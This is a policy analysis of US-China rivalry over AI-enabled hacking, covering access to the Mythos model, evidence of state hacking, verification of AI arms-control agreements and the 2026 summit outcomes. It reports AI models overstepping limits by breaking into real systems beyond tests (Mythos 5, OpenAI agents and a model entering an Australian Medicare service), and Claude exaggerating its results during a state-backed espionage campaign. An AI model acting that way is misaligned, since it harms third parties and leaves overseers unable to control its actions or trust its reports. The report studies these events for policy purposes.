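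As in the later test of Kimi K3, nobody was defending AISI's networks. Mythos Preview also started with network access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI said in April that it could not be sure Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

Newer models have weakened that reassurance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse, so an ordinary customer couldn't do this easily, but an intelligence agency might well be able to get the version without safeguards.

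A model with these abilities can also cause harm without being told to. The later Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its own report on 4 August, the same day as Bloomberg's story about Beijing's anxiety. If an American agency used such a model only to spy on a Chinese network, the model might still damage the network.

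### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations and named 12 of them. The programme, Project Glasswing, includes Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the security company CrowdStrike. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this approach "differential access". The aim is for makers of widely used software to find and fix its flaws before attackers get an equally good model. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

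China's exclusion raised concern that someone could use the model against Chinese software and financial systems, Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported in May.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. The export-control directive issued three days later led the company to take it offline worldwide. According to *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’* (Titcomb, 2026), the White House feared that hackers could get round the model's safeguards. WM reports that Mythos 5 returned within weeks for approved users on a licensed list.

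This meant that both Anthropic and the US government were now restricting China's access. When officials in Beijing asked in August why Anthropic was denying them access, part of the answer was probably that the company would have needed Washington's permission to grant it.

Chinese users of Windows or Chrome benefit when Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw that Mythos found, as long as they install the update. But Glasswing does much less for a Chinese bank's own software or a domestic operating system, because their developers can't run Mythos on their code. An American agency with access to Mythos could search that code for flaws if it obtained a copy. The Chinese government could therefore see Glasswing as an advantage for the NSA, although Anthropic regards it as a head start for defenders.

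Anthropic still has good reasons to refuse. A Chinese company that could use Mythos to fix its own software could also use it to attack American software, and Anthropic would struggle to tell which it was doing. Anthropic has also been the most hostile to Beijing of the leading American laboratories. Amodei has called China's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

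### The countermeasures Beijing was preparing

Beijing's planned sanctions and trade restrictions on American AI companies would have done little to protect China from Mythos, since their trigger was American action against Chinese AI companies, not a cyberattack. Anthropic also has no business in China, so The Next Web thought any penalty would be mainly a signal.

China had sent a more painful signal in June, when it imposed export controls on two American rare-earth firms after the Pentagon put Alibaba and the carmaker BYD on a list of companies it links to the Chinese military. A similar response over AI could hurt American manufacturers much more than a ban would hurt Anthropic.

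A Chinese equivalent of Mythos would address the security problem more directly. 360 named its system Tulongfeng. Zhou admitted that the model alone was weaker than Mythos, but said it matched Mythos when combined with the company's other tools. No outside test appears to have confirmed this. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reported that most assessments put China less than a year from having similar models, if it didn't have them already.

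Such a system could find flaws in Chinese software without Anthropic's help. It would also give Chinese hackers a better tool, and Americans would probably see it as a threat, just as Beijing sees Mythos as one.

### American fears of Chinese hacking

The American fear of Chinese hacking, which the editorial leaves out, has much more public evidence behind it.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed hacking group that the company exposed in May 2023. In February 2024 American security agencies said the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks and stayed inside some of them for at least five years. Many of the targets had little intelligence value. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these networks in a crisis or war, for example over Taiwan.

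CVERC reports published in 2024 dismissed Volt Typhoon as an American invention. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva.

The fear persisted in 2026. In August the US Justice Department and the FBI seized platforms that Chinese hackers had used to target NASA and the Federal Reserve, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*. A month later, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argued in *The Cyber Gap* that China hacks to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a conflict, and that the United States has neither the defences nor the credible threats to stop it.

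Volt Typhoon got into these networks before models like Mythos existed, so China did not need AI to threaten American infrastructure. But by 2025 Chinese hackers were using it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) mentions what Anthropic called the first documented cyberattack carried out largely by AI. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

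Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They directed Claude at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or reported passwords that didn't work, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automated attacks. Some outside researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail to check its account.

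The editorial's description of AI in offensive operations fits this campaign quite well, except that the model was American and the hackers worked for China. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but the episode shows how hard that restriction is to enforce. In September 2026 the company described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to automate research into software flaws and found several zero-days in a major security product. Martin recounts that two of the group's members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Mythos is easier to control because it has had far fewer approved users, but the NSA is one of them.

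The public record is lopsided partly because American companies and agencies regularly describe Chinese hacking in detail, while the NSA says almost nothing about its own hacking. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers years before large language models could have helped. China's fear of American hacking is reasonable even without proof that Mythos has played a part.

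### Whether AI favours the attacker

The editorial says both superpowers view AI through an "offense-dominant lens". People have long said that hacking favours the attacker, who needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them.

A model that finds flaws quickly could make the problem worse or better, depending on who uses it first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 80 of them. An attacker who runs the model first has 80 ways in. If the program's maker runs it first, fixes all 80 and gets everyone to install the fixes, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. The fixes also close any of those flaws that a government was already using in secret. A better model may then find some of the other 20, so the maker has to run each new model before attackers do.

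Fixes can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. This used to take weeks or months, but in June Anthropic reported that the latest models could do it within hours, according to iThome's *【資安週報】0608-0612，全球漏洞治理迎來新變革* (2026).

After a fix for a flaw appears, a company is exposed from the time attackers have built an attack until it installs the fix. A company that took 20 days to install a fix was safe when attackers needed 30 days, but it is exposed for almost the whole 20 days if attackers need only a few hours. In June the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered that the most dangerous flaws be fixed within three days, which would greatly shorten the exposure but not end it.

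Software makers face a similar delay. In July Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update. The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that the company still couldn't keep up and was leaving less serious flaws for later. CBINEWS's *AI发现的Windows漏洞太多，微软都修不过来* (2026) relays a warning from Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official who now advises Anthropic, that an attacker can combine four minor flaws into the equivalent of a serious one. Mythos is good at combining flaws in this way.

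A good deal of evidence favours the defenders, though. Mythos produces fewer false alarms than older models, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building a working attack on it. This saves programmers time. Defenders can also read their own source code, which outsiders often can't, and they can use open-weight models if an American company turns them away. According to Martin, reports of flaws had reached record levels by mid-September without a matching rise in attacks. If AI had simply made attacking easier, attacks would probably have risen too, although they can take months to come to light.

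The two governments can also make AI more useful to attackers by keeping software flaws secret. An agency that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker, or keep it secret and use it for hacking. The NSA has reasons to do both, since it also protects American government systems and has tested Mythos on classified ones. Since 2021 China has required software makers to report flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix is ready. Microsoft suspected in 2022 that this rule was helping Chinese state hackers.

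For now, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders when organisations are slow to install fixes, and helps defenders more when software makers fix flaws quickly. Operators of critical infrastructure tend to be slow because they can't casually restart the computers that run, for example, a power station. The editorial's fear is therefore more reasonable for infrastructure than for most other targets, in China or elsewhere.

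People who run little-known software may be slow to install fixes too. The security company Horizon3.ai used Mythos to find a serious flaw in Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing program. 三村 (2026) reported in *Horizon3、Claude Mythosを使いRejetto HFSの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-61500を発見* that attackers were exploiting it by 1 October. A minor program is less likely to make headlines, so many of the people running it may not hear about a flaw until attackers have used it against them.

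Known attacks are weak evidence of what the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security would do with a similar discovery. Criminals often attack as many servers as they can before the owners install a fix, and somebody soon notices. A government that wants access to one power company has good reason to use a flaw quietly and only once. The lack of a visible rise in attacks is therefore much better evidence about criminals than about spies.

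## Whether limits on AI cyber operations could be verified

An intelligence agency that uses a software flaw against one power company is hard to catch, and would be no easier to catch if its government promised to stop. The Standard called verifiable restraint "extraordinarily difficult", yet two sentences later it recommended formal protocols on AI cyber operations.

How badly those two statements conflict depends on what the protocols would contain. The governments could set up a hotline with almost no checking, but nobody yet knows how to check a promise not to use AI for hacking. The methods researchers have proposed for monitoring AI would mostly miss such hacking.

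### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their medium-range land-based missiles. Some types were hard to tell apart from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Experts from either country could check the readings against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, argues that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can't yet examine a model's weights and predict what harm it will do, at least not with evidence that all experts would accept.

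Software is also easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Inspectors who watch workers cut up a missile know that this missile is gone, but if a government deleted its hacking model in front of foreign inspectors, they couldn't know whether it had kept another copy.

Banning the ability to find flaws would take a useful tool away from defenders. Governments had a similar problem when they tried to control exports of hacking software, as Porter (2017) explains in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control*. Many hackers now do most of their work with ordinary administration programs that come with Windows. Porter, then at the security company FireEye, thought the most successful agreements had tried to change states' behaviour rather than the tools they own. But behaviour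 can be ambiguous too, since software that spies on a military headquarters might also let the intruder block its orders or send false ones.

Someone then has to work out who the intruder was. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) had no "smoking gun" and relied on small clues collected over time, such as the language settings in malware or the hackers' working hours. A careful government can plant such clues to incriminate another country. AI will probably make identification harder, because an agent can work at any hour and write new tools for each victim.

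Verifying an agreement limited to AI would also require determining whether a model or a person had done the hacking. Anthropic could do this in 2025 because the attackers used Claude through the company's own service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have had the logs.

The accused government could clear its name by opening its records, but it would almost certainly refuse. To prove it hadn't used Mythos against Chinese power stations, the NSA would have to show Chinese inspectors what it had used the model for, including its targets and the secret flaws it relied on. China could then fix those flaws or use them itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that past verification methods had to avoid such leaks to be politically acceptable.

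### Five kinds of agreement

The table lists possible agreements roughly in order of how much checking they need.

| Agreement | What a violation would look like | Who could detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hotline | Nobody answers in a crisis, or the answer is false | The caller notices silence at once, but may discover a lie much later |
| Notice of AI incidents | A government knows of a serious incident and keeps quiet | The victim, the AI company or a whistleblower |
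| Shared test methods | A developer skips a test or misreports the result | Anyone who can run the model |
| A promise to spare certain targets | Foreign hackers are inside a water company's control system | The victim, a security company or an intelligence agency |
| Limits on models or computing power | A hidden data centre, or a banned training run in a known one | Inspectors, satellites, chip makers or whistleblowers |

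Hotlines can fail, but the failure is usually obvious. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined. Washington knew the line had failed before China's defence ministry said that the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

Silence is harder to interpret when governments have promised to report incidents, because it may mean that nothing has happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim noticed and published an account. If they had broken into a Chinese company that noticed nothing, only OpenAI and perhaps the US government could have reported it. The incident channel that the US and China agreed on in September 2026 has the same weakness.

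The results of shared tests, which Singer proposed as a starting point, are easiest to check on open-weight models. American officials can download Kimi K3 and run the tests themselves, so a Chinese developer would risk exposure if it published false results. Chinese officials can't do this with Mythos, and would have to trust Anthropic or the Western institutes that have tested it.

The engineers who would write such tests can already meet on an international standards committee with American and Chinese members, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade. Andrade compares the task with aviation safety, where technicians agreed on how to take measurements before governments agreed on what to do about them.

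According to the editorial, a promise to spare certain targets is closest to what Beijing wanted. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, suggests a rule that would avoid much of the argument about intent. Some systems, such as a water plant's controls, contain nothing a spy would want, so Vish would treat any foreign military access to them as a violation, whatever the hackers intended. All UN members, including China, have already accepted that states shouldn't deliberately damage civilian infrastructure in peacetime, and Vish's rule would also forbid preparing to damage it.

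Vish proposed this as an American red line for China, backed by penalties, but the two governments could apply the same rule to each other. It would cover hacking with or without AI, so nobody would have to prove that a model was involved. The victim would still have to find the intruders, which took years in Volt Typhoon's case. Telephone networks would also cause disputes, because they are critical infrastructure and an obvious target for spying.

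### What happened after the 2015 accord

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies compete. The ban did not cover hacking for national security. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) also lists timely answers to requests for help with investigations, high-level talks twice a year, and a hotline for problems with those requests, but it mentions no inspections.

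Xi had strong reasons to agree. Washington was preparing sanctions that would have overshadowed his state visit, and Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. Segal and Laskai describe this in *A New Old Threat*, a Council on Foreign Relations brief.

FireEye then looked at 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Of these, 182 affected American networks. The groups' monthly intrusions fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 per cent fall in two years and said China appeared to be keeping its pledge.

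But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye concluded that the accord was only one of several influences. Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations, and in May 2014 the US Justice Department had indicted five army officers for commercial hacking.

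Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. Much of the work was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled. Scott Harold of RAND, an American research organisation, told The Cipher Brief that many observers suspected a temporary change of tactics. He thought China might have turned to targets in other countries.

Porter accepted that FireEye could have missed some intrusions. But its customers included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and he thought hacking on the old scale could not have continued unnoticed. He was probably right, although a few very valuable thefts could still have escaped attention.

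Even the intrusions FireEye found were hard to classify. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some of the groups were interested in navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. To determine whether such a theft broke the accord, an investigator would have to find out who used the stolen data.

The argument over compliance continued for years. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with hacking companies, including Siemens, for commercial advantage. The US government repeated the accusation of commercial hacking in a trade investigation published in March 2018. An article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's publication, called the investigation's evidence for the period after 2015 "rather limited". A year after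 the charges, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the accord but that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015, Reuters reported.

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the hacking that followed. Beijing may never have meant to stop and only wanted to avoid getting caught, or it may have seen little reason to keep its promise once Trump imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Either way, the accord depended heavily on what China stood to lose, which suggests that a pledge on AI would be fragile if relations worsened.

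The monitoring worked better than sceptics had expected, even though private companies did most of the public monitoring. Investigators can detect a fall from 60 intrusions a month to fewer than ten even if they miss quite a few. A promise to stay out of power grids would be much harder to monitor this way, because even one undetected intrusion could matter.

### Geneva and Lima

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, produced no commitments to verify. The two delegations had come to discuss different subjects.

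Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Andrade calls the statement brief and non-binding, but also the furthest Washington and Beijing had gone together on a common danger in 15 years. Andrade overlooks the 2015 accord, which was longer and more specific.

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word on human control of nuclear weapons. A violation would be software inside a secret command system, which no foreign inspector is likely to see. The statement also leaves room for AI to influence the decision to launch. An officer with a few minutes to respond might rely entirely on a model's warning, and a human would still formally be in control.

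The nuclear promise is nevertheless fairly believable because neither leader has much reason to let a machine make nuclear decisions. Yang wrote in September that the principle had been "untouched since". But both governments gain from hacking, so limiting it would mean giving up something they value. The success of the nuclear statement is therefore weak evidence that a similar pledge would work for AI cyber operations.

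### What researchers have proposed

Research on verifying AI agreements focuses on chips, which are much easier to count than copies of a model. Advanced chips use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2025), considers how the United States and China could check compliance with a bilateral deal if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

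Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large AI projects:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they have run | Some exist, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs development |
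| Sensors | Power use and other measurements show how much computing took place | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Already in use |

If the sensors in a data centre indicated 100 units of computing but the operator's declared projects accounted for only 80, inspectors would ask about the missing 20. They could also rerun parts of the declared projects on separate, trusted computers to check that the operator had described them honestly. Baker and colleagues think all six methods could eventually provide useful evidence, but many of the devices don't exist yet and nobody has tested them against a government trying to cheat.

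Another proposal would build the checks into new chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an agreement in which countries add special hardware to many of their data-centre chips and use it to prove that they are following the rules. In the simplest version, the hardware wouldn't stop anyone from breaking the rules, but if one country stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules too.

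All of this assumes that inspectors know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how easily inspectors could find hidden data centres of different sizes, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. One program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

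These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could hide data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They cite Epoch AI's finding that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them, and think many of the rest could be traced too, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They also don't examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement, which is the problem the editorial raises.

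*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would require owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors couldn't be confident about what it was doing. Inspectors would then make sure the chips stayed off. It is hard to imagine the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security accepting this for its own computers.

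*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that publishing research on verification could help people evade it.

### Why counting chips would miss most cyber operations

Baker and colleagues limit their work to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, roughly what it takes to train a frontier model. Hacking with a finished model takes far less computing power. If a model runs on 16 chips, an agency could use it inside an approved data centre with 10,000 chips, where it would take up 0.16 per cent of them, a share small enough to fall within the sensors' margin of error.

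Whistleblowers are also less likely to help, because a small hacking operation needs few people. Testing the AI products that companies sell to the public would not help either, since an agency can keep its own system private.

Chip security features and network taps might do better. In principle, they could show that a model had never left approved chips and that inspectors knew about all its uses. But such monitoring would expose the intelligence work that both governments want to keep secret. It would also come too late for models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which anyone can already download and run on unmonitored chips.

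Monitoring computing power could still help with future models. The two countries could agree to test each new frontier model before its wide release, and inspectors could look for large undeclared training runs. This might serve the "model safety" part of the editorial's request quite well. But a test would only measure how good a model was at finding flaws, so it wouldn't show which country's systems an agency later used the model to search.

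### Whether an unverified promise is worth making

Sceptics worry that a promise nobody can check would restrain only the country that keeps it. The United States might give up useful operations or relax its defences while China secretly continued its own operations. Officials in Beijing could fear the same of the United States. Before the May summit, Axios questioned whether either country could trust the other to follow rules on AI security.

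An article from the Council on Foreign Relations that month argued that under one approach, Washington could only "hope" that China complied with an agreement. It argued instead for "maximum pressure", meaning tighter export controls to widen the American lead. It rejected another option, which was to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change Beijing's priorities.

Promises can go unenforced even when violations are visible. Vish recalls that in 2021 Biden warned Russia of countermeasures if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Washington concentrated its penalties on the war. By 2023 attacks on American infrastructure had surged again, and the government hadn't carried out its threat. Better detection would not have solved this, because Washington already knew about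 the attacks.

This is a strong case against a broad pledge to stop using AI in cyber operations, but a much weaker one against talks and notification, which don't require either government to give up a weapon or relax its defences. Each government could also check some of what the other tells it. If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington could send Beijing the internet addresses they had used, and the bank could look for them in its records. That might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident, or at least give it a reason to wait before retaliating.

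Porter thought public evidence had helped the 2015 accord in a similar way. Security companies showed that Chinese hacking had fallen overall, which made it harder for a few ambiguous incidents to dominate American politics. He also pointed out that countries often accuse each other of violating arms control treaties without abandoning them.

Yang argues that the Cold War hotline is a poor model for much of AI, because nuclear weapons belong to a few governments and stay in known places, while AI models spread widely. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded model to attack a Chinese hospital, the White House might know no more than Beijing did. An honest US denial could still be useful, but Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

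## What the Washington and Shenzhen summits agreed on AI

In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, according to Bessent, they also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. They don't appear to have made any promise about AI hacking, so they never had to find out whether one could be verified.

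The Standard had feared that the summit would produce only sanctions and bans. The results were better than that, but fell well short of the formal protocols on AI cyber operations and model safety that the newspaper had hoped for.

### The September statements

Before the first AI talks of Trump's second term, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Reuters that the negotiators were "unlikely to solve any major problems". He expected them to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* carried his comments and reported that Bessent would lead the American side.

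The negotiators discussed AI before the leaders met. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report of 21 September, described these talks as part of that week's trade consultations. The earlier talks probably explain why both governments later referred to the "next" exchange on AI instead of the first.

The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and China published a list of eight outcomes the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each. The two passages are nearly identical, and each is three sentences long.

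| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", as IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so Beijing either didn't agree to the new term or saw no need to use it.

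"Superintelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than any human. A lawyer reading the American text literally could argue that "SI incident" excludes incidents involving many of the models now in use. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in wording probably doesn't reflect a real dispute. Triolo had thought the negotiators might at least define what they were discussing, but they used two names for it and published no definition.

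AI was the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds after the list that the two countries' militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could matter if an AI agent got into a military network and officers on the two sides needed to reach each other quickly. In September it was only a promise to sign something later. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the Chinese statement "light on details".

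Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted to keep it "always under human control". According to The Business Times, the two leaders had never before jointly addressed warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could threaten humanity. The agreement suited both because it doesn't require developers in either country to change what they do. Trump could sign it without accepting a limit on American companies, and Xi could present it as a step towards control.

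### What counts as an incident

Before the summit, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* listed questions the two governments needed to settle, including who would take part, how to treat open-weight models, whether China could use American models, how the dialogue related to chip controls, and whether other countries would join.

The September statements answer none of these questions fully. Bessent and He Lifeng lead the dialogue as well as the trade talks, but neither government has said who would work under them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the end of the 2024 Geneva channel, which did not survive the change of American president, mainly to how it was staffed. A channel run by the Treasury secretary has plenty of political weight, but he would need technical staff to tell him what an alert meant.

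The incident channel is even less defined. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it and what each government would tell the other.

In November, Bessent added that either government would be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That description is hard to apply to actual cases.

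In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's health ministry, Bessent's description suggests that Washington should have told Beijing if it considered the incident serious. Officials might disagree about whether it was, since there was no evidence that the model had reached private records, but an American AI system would still have broken into a Chinese government computer. OpenAI would also have had to tell Washington first.

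The attacks on South Korean banks that autumn are harder to classify. The attacker reportedly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but anyone can download that model, and DeepSeek may not have known about the attack. If the victim had been an American bank, Beijing could hardly have warned Washington about an attack it didn't know about, but Washington could still have used the channel to ask whether the Chinese government was involved.

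If the NSA used Mythos to enter a Chinese network, Beijing would certainly regard that as an incident, but Washington would not report it because the operation would be meant to stay secret. This kind of case was the editorial's main concern, and the channel offers the least protection against it.

Neither government has said publicly what should happen after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche called crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow a useful precedent. But he argued that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. As a result, one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

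Suppose Beijing reports that an American model has shut down part of a power grid. Washington might need a day to find out whether a company's test had gone wrong, a criminal had stolen access to the model, or an American agency was responsible. Unless the two governments had already agreed that a first reply could take a day, Chinese officials might interpret six hours of silence as an admission.

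An honest reply could also reveal secrets, such as the software flaws a model had used to break in. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the governments could start by sharing limited technical information that doesn't give away sensitive details, although distrust between them might hold back even that.

### What Bessent expected from Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again, Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to keep competing over AI but said they had to cooperate to reduce its risks and avoid misunderstandings.

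The new part was about testing. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of AI.

This is close to what Scott Singer proposed in May, and it is the closest either summit came to the protocol on model safety that the editorial called for. If Chinese testers found a good way to test whether a model would help someone attack a water plant, American testers could use it on American models without showing China the results.

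However, EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not mention testing or the other work Bessent described. Comparing testing methods also doesn't oblige anyone to use them, so even if an exchange taught both governments much more about how to test models, companies in either country could still be free to release models untested.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said afterwards that they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but hadn't discussed exactly what the word meant.

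He also said they had agreed on the need for guardrails. BigGo Finance gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), quotes him as saying "joint guardrails" and notes that he gave no details. The missing details matter more than the adjective because a guardrail could be anything from the incident channel, which the leaders had already agreed on, to a ban on a particular use of AI.

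Even so, this was a partial change for a president who had called AI risks a hoax in September. But on the same day, at the APEC leaders' meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned regulation could hamper innovation.

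The two positions can be reconciled. Trump may be willing to make a few arrangements directly with Xi while refusing rules that other countries or international bodies would help write. He may also have been describing a friendly conversation as an agreement. The Chinese account somewhat supports the second explanation.

In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should improve communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that humans always control the technology. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two sides agreed. Its summary of Trump's remarks doesn't mention AI. The only new agreement the article reports is to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan might or might not cover AI.

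The most specific claim about Shenzhen came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He counted this among the trip's main achievements. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He said in one sentence that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

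The broadest of these rules would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, or software deciding where to send spare parts. The narrowest would apply only to the start of a large operation, so AI systems could select every target themselves once a general had ordered it.

"Involved" is also vague. An officer with an hour to approve 200 targets proposed by a model has 18 seconds for each, so the officer is involved in every decision but probably isn't making many of them.

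Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that none of this appeared in a written statement released after the talks. Xi's phrase about human control is consistent with Bessent's account, but also with there having been no military agreement. The leaders may well have agreed on the principle in conversation, but the Chinese government published nothing that would tell its own military what it had promised.

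Biden and Xi's 2024 promise on nuclear weapons covered much less than the Shenzhen promise, but it had agreed wording whose meaning officials could debate. Because the Shenzhen promise has no agreed wording, Washington and Beijing would first have to establish what the leaders said if they ever disagreed about it.

### Whether the dialogue has met

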